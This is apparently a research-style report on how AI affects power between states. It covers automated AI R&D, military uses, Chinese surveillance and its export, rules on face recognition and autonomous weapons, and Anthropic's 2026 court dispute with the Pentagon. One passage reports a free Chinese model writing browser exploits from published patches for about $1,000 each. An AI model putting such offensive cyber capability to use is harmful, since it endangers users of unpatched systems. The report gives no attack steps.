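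That could change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a naive extrapolation that puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that the last stages of research will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones, which nobody outside the companies can check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

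Even people with inside access disagree about how far AI R&D has been automated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A foreign government, which sees much less, could easily overestimate or underestimate an American lead.

A sudden lead might also be brief. Stewart reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year, so countries that could not afford it at first would soon be able to. To gain lasting power from a lead, a state would have to quickly turn it into something harder to copy than software.

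### Ding's case for slow diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies that improve many industries at once shift power over decades, and that most of the benefit goes to the country that adopts them most widely. Such a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each trade more than it needs a few brilliant inventors.

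Ding draws this lesson from three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists, but Britain pulled ahead because it had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery. In the second, Germany led in chemistry, then the most advanced industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because American factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, with help from new engineering schools. In the third, Japan captured much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It never overtook the United States, where companies across industries adopted computers faster and universities trained far more people in software.

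Three cases cannot prove a general law, and each has other explanations. Japan's growth slowed after a property and stock market bubble burst, which had little to do with computers. Ding's point about speed has wider support. After the first power stations opened, American factories took about four decades to get most of their mechanical power from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign whole buildings and production lines to benefit.

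Ding thinks many people overestimate China because they look at its inventions and overlook how slowly it adopts them. In a 2023 article, he split the indicators in an international innovation index into two groups. China's average rank was about 14th in the world on those that measure new inventions and about 47th on those that measure their spread. Chinese businesses had been slower than American ones to adopt cloud computing, and far fewer Chinese than American universities could train AI engineers to a good basic standard.

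Most of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and China's government has since made adoption its main goal for AI. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are interested in goals other than building the most capable model, partly because of this policy and partly because of limits on their industry. State media's adoption figures for manufacturers are weak evidence of progress, because a company may count as an adopter if just one office uses a chatbot. Output per worker in the companies that adopted AI would be a better test of Ding's view.

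AI could also break the historical pattern, because it might do the work of the engineers whom Ding considers important. If AI agents can redesign a company's software and procedures, a country will need fewer trained people to spread the technology, and that might take years instead of decades. The main limit would then be the compute to run the agents, and the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. People would still have to build factories and power lines, and managers would still have to agree to new ways of working. Ding's theory is therefore a better guide to manufacturing than to programming or hacking.

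### What AI changes on the battlefield

Armies also need time to absorb new technology. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argue that electricity changed warfare gradually, through uses as different as radio and submarines, and favoured countries with strong electrical industries. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow a similar course.

Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report, offer a more detailed framework, though they call their findings preliminary. They advise American forces to look for ways of using AI that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. They add that the American military might have to change important parts of how it traditionally fights. Their four competitions have different implications for weaker states:

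- **Quantity against quality.** AI can let cheap drones do work that once needed expensive aircraft and skilled pilots. Mass then becomes more useful, which helps a country such as Ukraine that could never afford a large modern air force. But building weapons in huge numbers takes factories, so China may gain more than any small state.
- **Hiding against finding.** AI can search images and signals faster than people can, but it can also create convincing decoys and false signals. The weaker side usually has more to hide, so it gains if deception works, as Iran gained by hiding its missiles.
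- **Central against dispersed command.** AI can give a distant headquarters a better view of the battle, which may tempt generals to make every decision themselves. Under mission command, a commander sets the aim and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it, so units can continue fighting when jamming cuts their links. Rulers who fear a coup are often unwilling to give junior officers such freedom. This could prevent some dictatorships from using AI well, and it may also be a problem for China, whose armed forces answer to the Communist Party.
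- **Cyber attack against cyber defence.** Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3, a free Chinese model, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from repairs that the browser's makers had published but users had not yet received. A poor country can now afford such attacks, but may be slow to repair its own systems. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best American models on cybersecurity, so the richest states still have better tools.

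Together, these competitions may make a weaker state harder to conquer if it has time to prepare. They add much less to its ability to fight far from home, which requires ships, aircraft and supplies. A weak state that can neither make drones nor protect its networks could end up worse off, especially against a neighbour that can.

### Signs of a shift large enough to matter for war

Powell's condition for war concerns large, sudden changes in a state's chance of winning. A gap of 18 points on an index of office and programming tasks cannot show whether such a change has happened, because nobody knows how the points translate into military strength. Other observations would be more informative:

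- Chinese models fall more than 14 months behind on unpublished tests, the most in Epoch AI's record, and stay there through several releases. A few weeks of American gains in autumn 2026 are not enough.
- AI takes over the most important steps of AI research at one company, and rivals cannot reproduce the results within a few months. METR saw only early signs of the first part.
- A country goes from a new weapon design to mass production in months. Faster research would otherwise produce plans that its factories could not carry out before the other side responded.
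- One side regularly finds the other's submarines or mobile missile launchers. It would keep this secret, but outsiders might notice the other side suddenly changing its patrols or rushing to build more launchers.
- An army with better AI quickly defeats a well-prepared opponent of about the same size and wealth. The war with Iran was too unequal to show this.

There is some public evidence of the first two and none of the other three. But a leader who thinks AI will be decisive may not wait for new weapons to appear, since by then it might be too late to attack.

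## What AI surveillance gives the states that use it, and how it spreads

Close surveillance of its people might give a government more power over its rivals by preventing unrest at home or by providing data that helps its companies build better AI. Economists have looked for both effects in China, where police forces publish many of their purchases, and found some evidence of each, but only for face recognition and mostly for the 2010s. Chinese companies sell surveillance systems abroad, as do American, European and Israeli ones.

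### How the systems work

Face recognition software finds each face in video from a street camera and turns it into a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person give similar lists, so the police can compare a list with those from other cameras to follow someone across a city, or with those from identity card photographs to find out who the person is.

Large facial-recognition searches produce false matches. In 2018 a police department in Heilongjiang, in north-east China, ordered a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images, according to Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman's *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022). If the software mistook only one stranger in a million for the person in the picture, a search of 30 million images would produce about 30 false matches. Facial recognition is therefore much more useful to police who can check the matches against other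 records.

Mobile phones supply many of these records. A phone regularly contacts nearby masts, and police equipment on the street can pick up the identifying codes of phones that pass. Chinese law requires people to show identification when they buy a phone number, so the police can usually trace a code to a name. They can file train tickets, hotel stays, car registrations and past arrests under the same identity number. Software then checks new sightings against rules, such as one that bars a certain person from leaving her home district, and alerts an officer if a rule is broken. The officer decides whether to stop her.

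States can also use language models to work out what people mean when they write to one another. Older censorship software searched for banned words, and users got round it with puns and allusions. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked file of 133,000 texts for a system that used a language model to flag anything sensitive about politics, social life or the military. A list of banned words would probably have missed one of the texts, which used an old saying, that the monkeys scatter when the tree falls, to comment on how quickly power is lost.

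Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, say that AI now does much of the censoring of the Chinese internet. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller companies, which must by law remove banned material. After reading more than 100 job advertisements for censors, Ryan and colleagues concluded that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) warns that the state may also come to use AI to shape what people think.

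AI has also spread through the Chinese justice system. iFlytek is a major supplier of the system's language models, and the government is pushing courts to let AI recommend verdicts and sentences as well as draft paperwork. Commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because few customers need those languages, so the state is paying for models that can monitor text, audio and video in them. Some of these models are already being tested. But Ryan and colleagues rely heavily on tenders, company filings and job advertisements, which are better evidence of what officials want than of how well the systems work.

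### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is the best-documented case of such a system in full use. In 2014, after several deadly attacks, the Chinese government began a campaign there against what it calls terrorism and extremism. From 2017 it held Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps that it described as vocational training centres. Most outside estimates put the number held at a million or more.

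A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform helped officials choose whom to investigate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the phone app that officers used to access it. The app prompted officers to record details such as a person's height, blood type and political affiliation. The platform also drew on data about electricity use and the movements of phones, identity cards and cars. It flagged people who used someone else's phone, consumed more electricity than normal or left their home area without permission. Much of this needed no advanced AI. Under one rule, for example, police were to investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else.

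According to an internal bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to the camps and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. The Chinese government called the documents fabrications.

The system showed police and officials where to look but did not replace them. Xinjiang advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in the year from August 2016, and officials collected much of the information by visiting families at home. Because the camps, checkpoints and new police stations appeared at about the same time as the software, nobody can say how much of the later quiet was due to the software and how much to mass detention.

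### Whether face recognition prevents unrest

In the rest of China, police forces bought face recognition at different times and in different amounts, so economists can compare places. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined almost three million government contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They identified the contracts awarded to 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies and compared prefectures (in most cases, a city and its surroundings) quarter by quarter.

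Police in China bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people elsewhere join in, and storms do not depend on police budgets. After unrest that the researchers could attribute to the weather, purchases rose by about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks.

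Places with more unrest buy more face recognition, so a simple comparison would make it look as if the technology caused unrest. To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, the economists instead measured how strongly unrest responded to the weather. In a prefecture with an average stock of face recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised it by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same weather raised unrest by only about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. Face recognition combined with new cameras cut the effect of the weather by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, nor did AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools.

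This result is less certain than the finding that unrest leads to purchases. It is statistically significant in two of the four versions of the calculation, and just misses the usual threshold in the simplest one. Police forces that bought a lot of face recognition may also have changed in other ways, for example by infiltrating protest groups. The largest category of unrest in the data is threats, such as calls for a boycott, so a fall in the count may not mean that the government was safer from revolt. Beraja and his co-authors do not think AI is the main reason for China's stability. Their results also provide little evidence about Xinjiang, because their main calculations leave out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of police AI contracts there.

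### Whether surveillance makes companies better at AI

A police contract gives a company money and may give it access to data. Beraja and colleagues studied companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with high recent unrest. Within two years, such a company had registered about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract, in a place with similar unrest, came from another public body, such as a hospital. That difference is large because few companies in the industry exported at all.

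Some of the benefit seems to come from the size of the company or the contract. Police suppliers gained about ten more products than companies with other government contracts in places with similar levels of unrest. When the economists accounted for size, the difference fell to four, and in one version of the calculation it was not statistically significant.

The 2022 study by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman isolates the effect of data better, because every company in its main comparison had a police contract. In the three years after their first contract, companies working for prefectures with many high-resolution cameras per person released about two more commercial products (an increase of 20 percent) and about three more government products (52 percent) than companies working for prefectures with few. A company can use the same video, or software trained on it, to recognise suspects for the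 police and shoppers for a retail chain. The companies in camera-rich prefectures were older and better funded, but they had not been pulling ahead before they won the contracts. However, Beraja and colleagues could count only the cameras, not the data the police handed over.

Neither study shows that the advantage carries over to general models such as chatbots and coding agents. *AI-tocracy* covers only face-recognition companies, so it cannot rule out that the boom drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI. Data from police cameras probably helps little, because language models learn mostly from text and computer code, and what Chinese developers lack most is chips. People and experience move more easily between the two fields. Yan Junjie, a former vice-president of the face-recognition company SenseTime, founded MiniMax, which made the best Chinese model in the December 2026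 ranking.

Surveillance has also hurt Chinese AI companies. In October 2019 the US government restricted exports to SenseTime, iFlytek, the camera maker Hikvision and others because of their part in the repression in Xinjiang. Censorship rules burden every developer of language models. According to Ryan and colleagues, a 2025 national standard requires developers to reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal or undesirable", and to test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Chinese models have usually stayed within months of American ones despite such rules, so the burden cannot be crippling. But there is no good evidence that surveillance has helped China's general models overall.

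### Who sells surveillance systems

In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the AI Global Surveillance Index, the first broad attempt to count the countries that use AI surveillance. He found it in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50, while American companies supplied 32. About half of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, a larger share than among closed autocracies, though many democracies legally limit how their police use it.

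Feldstein's index records whether a country has a system, but not how heavily the police use it or whether they use it lawfully. He compiled it with one full-time researcher and some volunteers. When Beraja, Kao and colleagues checked his 1,300 sources for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), they could confirm AI trade deals in only 313. Feldstein's 2022 update covers 179 countries and adds social media monitoring, but it does not separate lawful from unlawful use either.

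Beraja and his co-authors then searched company websites and news reports, and found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest seller, with 250 deals, but that was only 15 percent of the total. The United States came second with 215, and more than 70 percent of the deals came from other countries. Germany made 124 deals for "smart city" systems, compared with China's 158.

The sellers, buyers and products vary widely. Huawei sold a "safe city" system to Laos in 2015. In 2018 the German company Bosch supplied security equipment for the bridge that links Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. In 2020 an Israeli company sold software to Brazil's federal police for use against drug smugglers. Western companies have also equipped the Chinese police. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had sold face recognition to the Shanghai police.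 In 2025 the Associated Press reported that American companies had helped design and build China's surveillance systems.

Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies bought more than twice as many systems on average as autocracies and weak democracies did, perhaps because they are richer. China was unusual in selling more to the less democratic countries:

| Average number of deals per buying country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
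|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

China's exports of other advanced products do not lean toward autocracies and weak democracies in the same way. Relative to those exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a country if it was an autocracy or weak democracy. American exports had no such bias. These figures depend on what companies choose to announce, and American companies may not disclose sales to dictators. But China still stands out when Beraja and colleagues exclude American deals from the comparison.

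### Why governments buy them

The timing of purchases suggests that buyers' wishes matter as much as any Chinese plan to spread its methods. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. The estimate is imprecise, and its lower end is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. But purchases had not been rising before the unrest, and mature democracies did not buy more when unrest rose. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment in construction did not. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy the systems, which would be surprising if Beijing were using aid to promote them.

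Supply still helps explain why these governments turn to China. Chinese companies developed their products for police forces that wanted to suppress unrest, and had a large home market to learn from. The Chinese government may also subsidise sales to friendly autocracies, though Beraja and colleagues could not test this. American restraint is a weaker explanation, because only three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced limits on such sales, and China already favoured autocracies before the first of them did so in 2018. The political scientist Sheena Greitens likewise argued in 2020 that China's interests, its companies' market power and conditions in the buying countries all played a part.

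A government that wants such a system can also find another seller. Election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. It declined by a similar amount in those that bought American systems in such years, though that estimate is less certain. Beraja and his co-authors think the purchases were more likely one of several steps, along with harassing the opposition, that rulers took to tighten control. They do not conclude that the technology caused the decline.

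In their data, only one of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought little. But if the six transitions had fallen at random among the 44 countries, the group of 21 would have had one or none about 11 percent of the time, so the difference is weak evidence that the systems keep autocrats in power.

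### Surveillance and war

None of these studies measures military power or conflict between states. To test for an effect on war, researchers would have to track each country's disputes before and after it bought surveillance systems. Wars between states are so rare that the 136 countries that have bought these systems since 2008 would provide very few cases.

Surveillance could make war less or more likely. A ruler who is safer from unrest has less need of a foreign quarrel to distract the public, one of the routes to war that Burdette and colleagues considered. But he also has less to fear from people who oppose a war. Reuters reported in 2023 that face recognition had helped the Russian police arrest hundreds of protesters. After the invasion of Ukraine, the police used cameras in the Moscow metro to detain some people before they could protest. This may have made it easier for the government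 to continue the war, but it is not evidence that the cameras made the invasion more likely.

A camera network can also help an enemy. In January 2024 Ukraine's security service said that Russia had hacked two cameras in residential areas of Kyiv and used them to watch the city's air defences. Britain and Australia have ordered Chinese-made cameras removed from sensitive government sites for fear of spying. A government that buys a city-wide system from a potential adversary may therefore gain control over its own people but also become easier to attack.

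## Whether differences in AI rules and values lead to conflict

Police in democracies and dictatorships can buy the same cameras, but they have different legal powers to use them. Whether such differences set countries against each other, as many people assume, depends on how different the rules are in practice and on whether having different systems of government makes countries fight more often.

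### How far the rules differ

| | Police face recognition | Bulk data | State access to company data | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Wide use with few outside checks | Police link identity, travel and phone records | Companies must help intelligence agencies | Favours banning a very narrow class |
| United States | No general federal law; rules vary by state and city | Agencies collect foreigners' messages and buy Americans' data | Court orders and secret intelligence orders, which companies can challenge | Legal after senior officials review them |
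| European Union | Ban on live use, with three exceptions | Courts forbid blanket storage of phone records except during serious security threats | Mostly a matter for national law | Each member state decides |
| Britain | Legal under general policing and privacy law | Intelligence agencies collect it under warrants | Ministers can secretly order companies to help, if a judge approves | Requires "context-appropriate" human involvement |
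| Russia | Wide use, including against protesters | Phone companies store messages for up to six months | The security service connects directly to networks | Opposes new binding limits |

The European Union has the most detailed rules on face recognition. Its AI Act of 2024 bans the police from using it on live video in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, or to find people suspected of certain serious crimes, such as murder or drug trafficking, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start at once and ask for approval within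 24 hours.

The Act is less strict about recorded video. It provides for approval within 48 hours when police search old footage for a suspect, but exempts searches that first identify the suspect. The Act also does not apply to AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore sets no limits on autonomous weapons and does not stop intelligence services from using systems that it bars the police from using.

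Governments in the European Union have also interpreted their powers very differently. In 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and let the police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Critics said this use of face recognition violated the AI Act.

The United States has no general federal law on face recognition. San Francisco banned its police from using it in 2019 and other cities followed, but most American police forces can use it. The company Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a search engine for faces. Dutch regulators fined the company €30.5 million in 2024, while American police departments pay for its services.

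American law protects citizens' data better than foreigners' data, but it has gaps. In 2008 Congress authorised intelligence agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants, and the agencies also obtain messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without one. In a court brief, ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, describe how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and warn of the dangers of applying AI to it.

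Chinese privacy law restrains companies more than the state. In 2020 a law professor won a case against a safari park in Hangzhou that had required visitors to scan their faces. A law passed the next year requires cameras in public places to be necessary for public security, a condition that hardly limits the police. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work. Western governments also force companies to hand over data, but the companies can challenge the orders in independent courts.

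Democracies also use face recognition heavily. British police scanned almost 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024. But after a man sued South Wales Police, an appeal court ruled in 2020 that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, and the force had to change its policy. In Russia, police used cameras in the Moscow metro to find a lone protester, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this had violated the protester's rights. Russia had left the court's system by then and did not intend to obey the ruling.

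### Rules on autonomous weapons

The rules on weapons are more alike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon recognises three levels of autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon needs no such supervision.

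American policy bans none of the three. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main directive on the subject, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has never had a clear definition. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three formulas for human control among Australia's military partners, including the American phrase.

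China told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that met several criteria, including killing indiscriminately and being impossible to stop after launch. A drone swarm that its operators could switch off would remain legal. The ban would restrict China little, since few armies would want the weapons it covered.

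American policy may loosen. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to revise its directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed revision could endanger American troops and their allies. Hegseth has since proposed a separate command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026) reports that the Pentagon is already working to a timetable for it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

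Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law with stricter rules. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would have to record failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the draft would ban the armed forces from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

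### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, went to court over who should set limits on the government's use of AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

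Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that kill without human control, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency that has lawfully bought millions of records from data brokers can now use AI to combine them into a profile of each person.

The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic forbade. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal anyway. The Pentagon objected to a company having any say in the matter. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never have a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might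 use a Korean War-era law to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The judge also blocked Trump's order and a ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic.
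- In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case was still open in November.

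The dispute shows an important difference between the United States and China, where an AI company could hardly sue the armed forces over such a question and win even once. But the dispute gives China little reason to feel safer. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, and its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. Both limits were only contractual promises, because Anthropic could not see or stop what the Pentagon did with Claude.

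### What people in different countries think

Opinions about surveillance differ between countries, though probably less than polls suggest. *Between Security and Convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) reports a survey of internet users in four countries about face recognition. About two-thirds of Chinese respondents accepted the technology, compared with about half of the British and Americans and fewer than two in five Germans.

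Chinese respondents may not always say what they think. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) found that asking people directly about the Chinese government inflated support for it by about 25 percentage points, compared with a method that hides each person's answer. Many people also know little about what the systems do. When Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) told Chinese students how the state could use its "social credit" records for repression, the students' support for the system fell.

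Public opinion is more uniform on autonomous weapons. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 28 countries around the end of 2020 for a campaign against such weapons. On average, 62 percent of respondents opposed their use, as did small majorities in the United States, China and Russia. But this opposition may not survive competition between states. In a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz, Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when told that other countries were developing them or that the weapons would protect American troops.

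Specialists have similar reservations. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Of these, 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer strongly opposed work on military surveillance or logistics. Paul Lushenko, an American officer and political scientist, found that senior American officers' trust in military AI depended partly on human oversight. Outsiders cannot easily ask Chinese officers the same questions.

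None of this suggests that the peoples of the rival powers want incompatible things from military AI. Their governments may, but if so, the difference comes more from their political systems than from public values.

### Whether unlike states fight more

Political scientists have no statistics on AI rules and war, but they have studied for decades whether forms of government affect the risk of war. Their best-known finding, called the democratic peace, is that democracies often fight non-democracies but have rarely, if ever, fought wars against each other. Imai and Lo (2021) calculated that an overlooked cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain away this pattern.

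Critics of the democratic peace dispute its cause more than the pattern itself. Farber and Gowa (1995) found no clear effect of shared democracy on war before 1914, and argued that democracies kept the peace after 1945 because they had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. Erik Gartzke has attributed more of the peace to trade, open capital markets and shared interests. The democratic peace also does not by itself show that differences between political systems lead to war, because it does not predict peace between two dictatorships, even though their systems are alike.

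In *The Effects of Political Similarity on the Onset of Militarized Disputes* (2000), Suzanne Werner measured how long pairs of states went between 1816 and 1985 without a militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Pairs with similar political institutions stayed out of disputes longer, even after she accounted for the effect of democracy. Scott Bennett (2006) likewise found fewer disputes between two strongly autocratic states than between an autocracy and a democracy, though the reduction was smaller than for two democracies.

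Most militarised disputes kill nobody, so Werner's result is more about friction than war. To illustrate the scale with invented figures, suppose that a pair of unlike states has a 1 percent chance of a dispute each year, that a similar pair has half that chance, and that one dispute in 20 becomes a war. Over 20 years, the unlike pair would have about a 1 percent chance of war and the similar pair about half a percent. Long-standing rivals such as the United States and China face a higher risk, but for reasons that include Taiwan and their alliances.

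Other studies measure what governments want instead of how they rule, mostly by comparing their votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Gartzke found in 1998 that states with similar voting records had fewer disputes, and that much of the apparent effect of democracy disappeared once he accounted for votes. But disputes can also change how states vote. Two governments that fall out over a border, for example, may start to vote against each other on unrelated issues.

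States with similar political systems have also fought each other. China and the Soviet Union, both communist, fought on their border in 1969, and China invaded communist Vietnam ten years later. In 1972 President Nixon went to Beijing to improve relations, although China was still in the Cultural Revolution and the two countries' values were very different. The difference between the American and Chinese political systems has lasted since 1949, so it cannot by itself explain why relations between the two countries improve at some times and worsen at others.

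### Haas's explanation

In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), the political scientist Mark Haas argues that leaders judge threats partly by ideological distance, meaning how far their own beliefs about legitimate government are from another leader's. In his account, this distance makes leaders fear that the other side's ideas will spread and encourage opposition at home. It also leads them to expect that people with opposed beliefs will eventually become enemies. Finally, it makes leaders misunderstand each other more, because they interpret the same words and gestures differently.

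Haas looks at leaders' beliefs as well as institutions, so his theory can explain change. He attributes the end of the Cold War largely to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose ideas moved closer to those of Western leaders while the Soviet Union still had its nuclear weapons. The leaders of two communist states can also be ideologically far apart, as Mao and Khrushchev were when each accused the other of betraying Marxism.

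The first effect is the easiest to see in disputes about AI. In 2013 the Chinese Communist Party's Document No. 9, an internal circular, listed constitutional democracy, civil society and a free press among the dangers facing the party. The party therefore has good reason to fear Amodei's proposal that democracies should use their AI advantage to weaken autocracies from within. It would have less reason to fear an equally powerful country that did not want to change its political system.

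Haas's critics question whether ideological differences come before rivalry. Ido Oren pointed out in 1995 that leading Americans, including the young scholar Woodrow Wilson, admired imperial Germany's government in the late nineteenth century but came to see it as an autocracy as Germany became a rival. If leaders exaggerate ideological differences because they already have a quarrel, studying what they say will make ideology look more important than it is. Realists add that states often ignore ideology when they need allies, as Britain and the United States did when they sided with Stalin against Hitler. Haas accepts that such alliances happen, and his later work tries to explain when they do.

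### Disputes that stay short of war

The United States and the European Union disagree strongly about surveillance and AI but are not military rivals. The EU's highest court struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. In December 2025 the American government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had promoted the EU's technology rules, from entering the country. Differences in rules directly caused both disputes, but the results were lawsuits, negotiations and a visa ban, and nobody expected a war.

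Sanctions and hacking are more hostile, but they are not war either, and governments often choose them to avoid fighting. They could still lead towards war if they changed the balance of power, destroyed trust or drew in armed forces. Differences over AI might lead towards war in four main ways.

### Looser limits and military advantage

A country that accepts fewer limits might build better weapons, which would make its rivals feel less safe. The appeals court in Washington took a version of this argument seriously. But the limits that democracies have imposed rule out very little. In February 2026, the same month Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, American planners were using Claude to help select targets in Iran. American policy also doesn't forbid the autonomous weapons that China might build.

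Removing human control can also make a weapon worse. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, largely automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. An army that relaxes its rules before its systems are reliable may lose more than it gains.

Any advantage a state gains from looser rules is unlikely to last. A rival can rewrite a directive in months, as Trump's order to the Pentagon shows, but may need years to build a chip factory. Differences in rules will therefore rarely cause the sudden shift in power that makes preventive war tempting, though they could give both sides a reason to keep lowering their standards.

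Looser rules on surveillance have brought only a narrow benefit so far, mainly to companies that make face recognition.

### Rules as evidence of hostile intent
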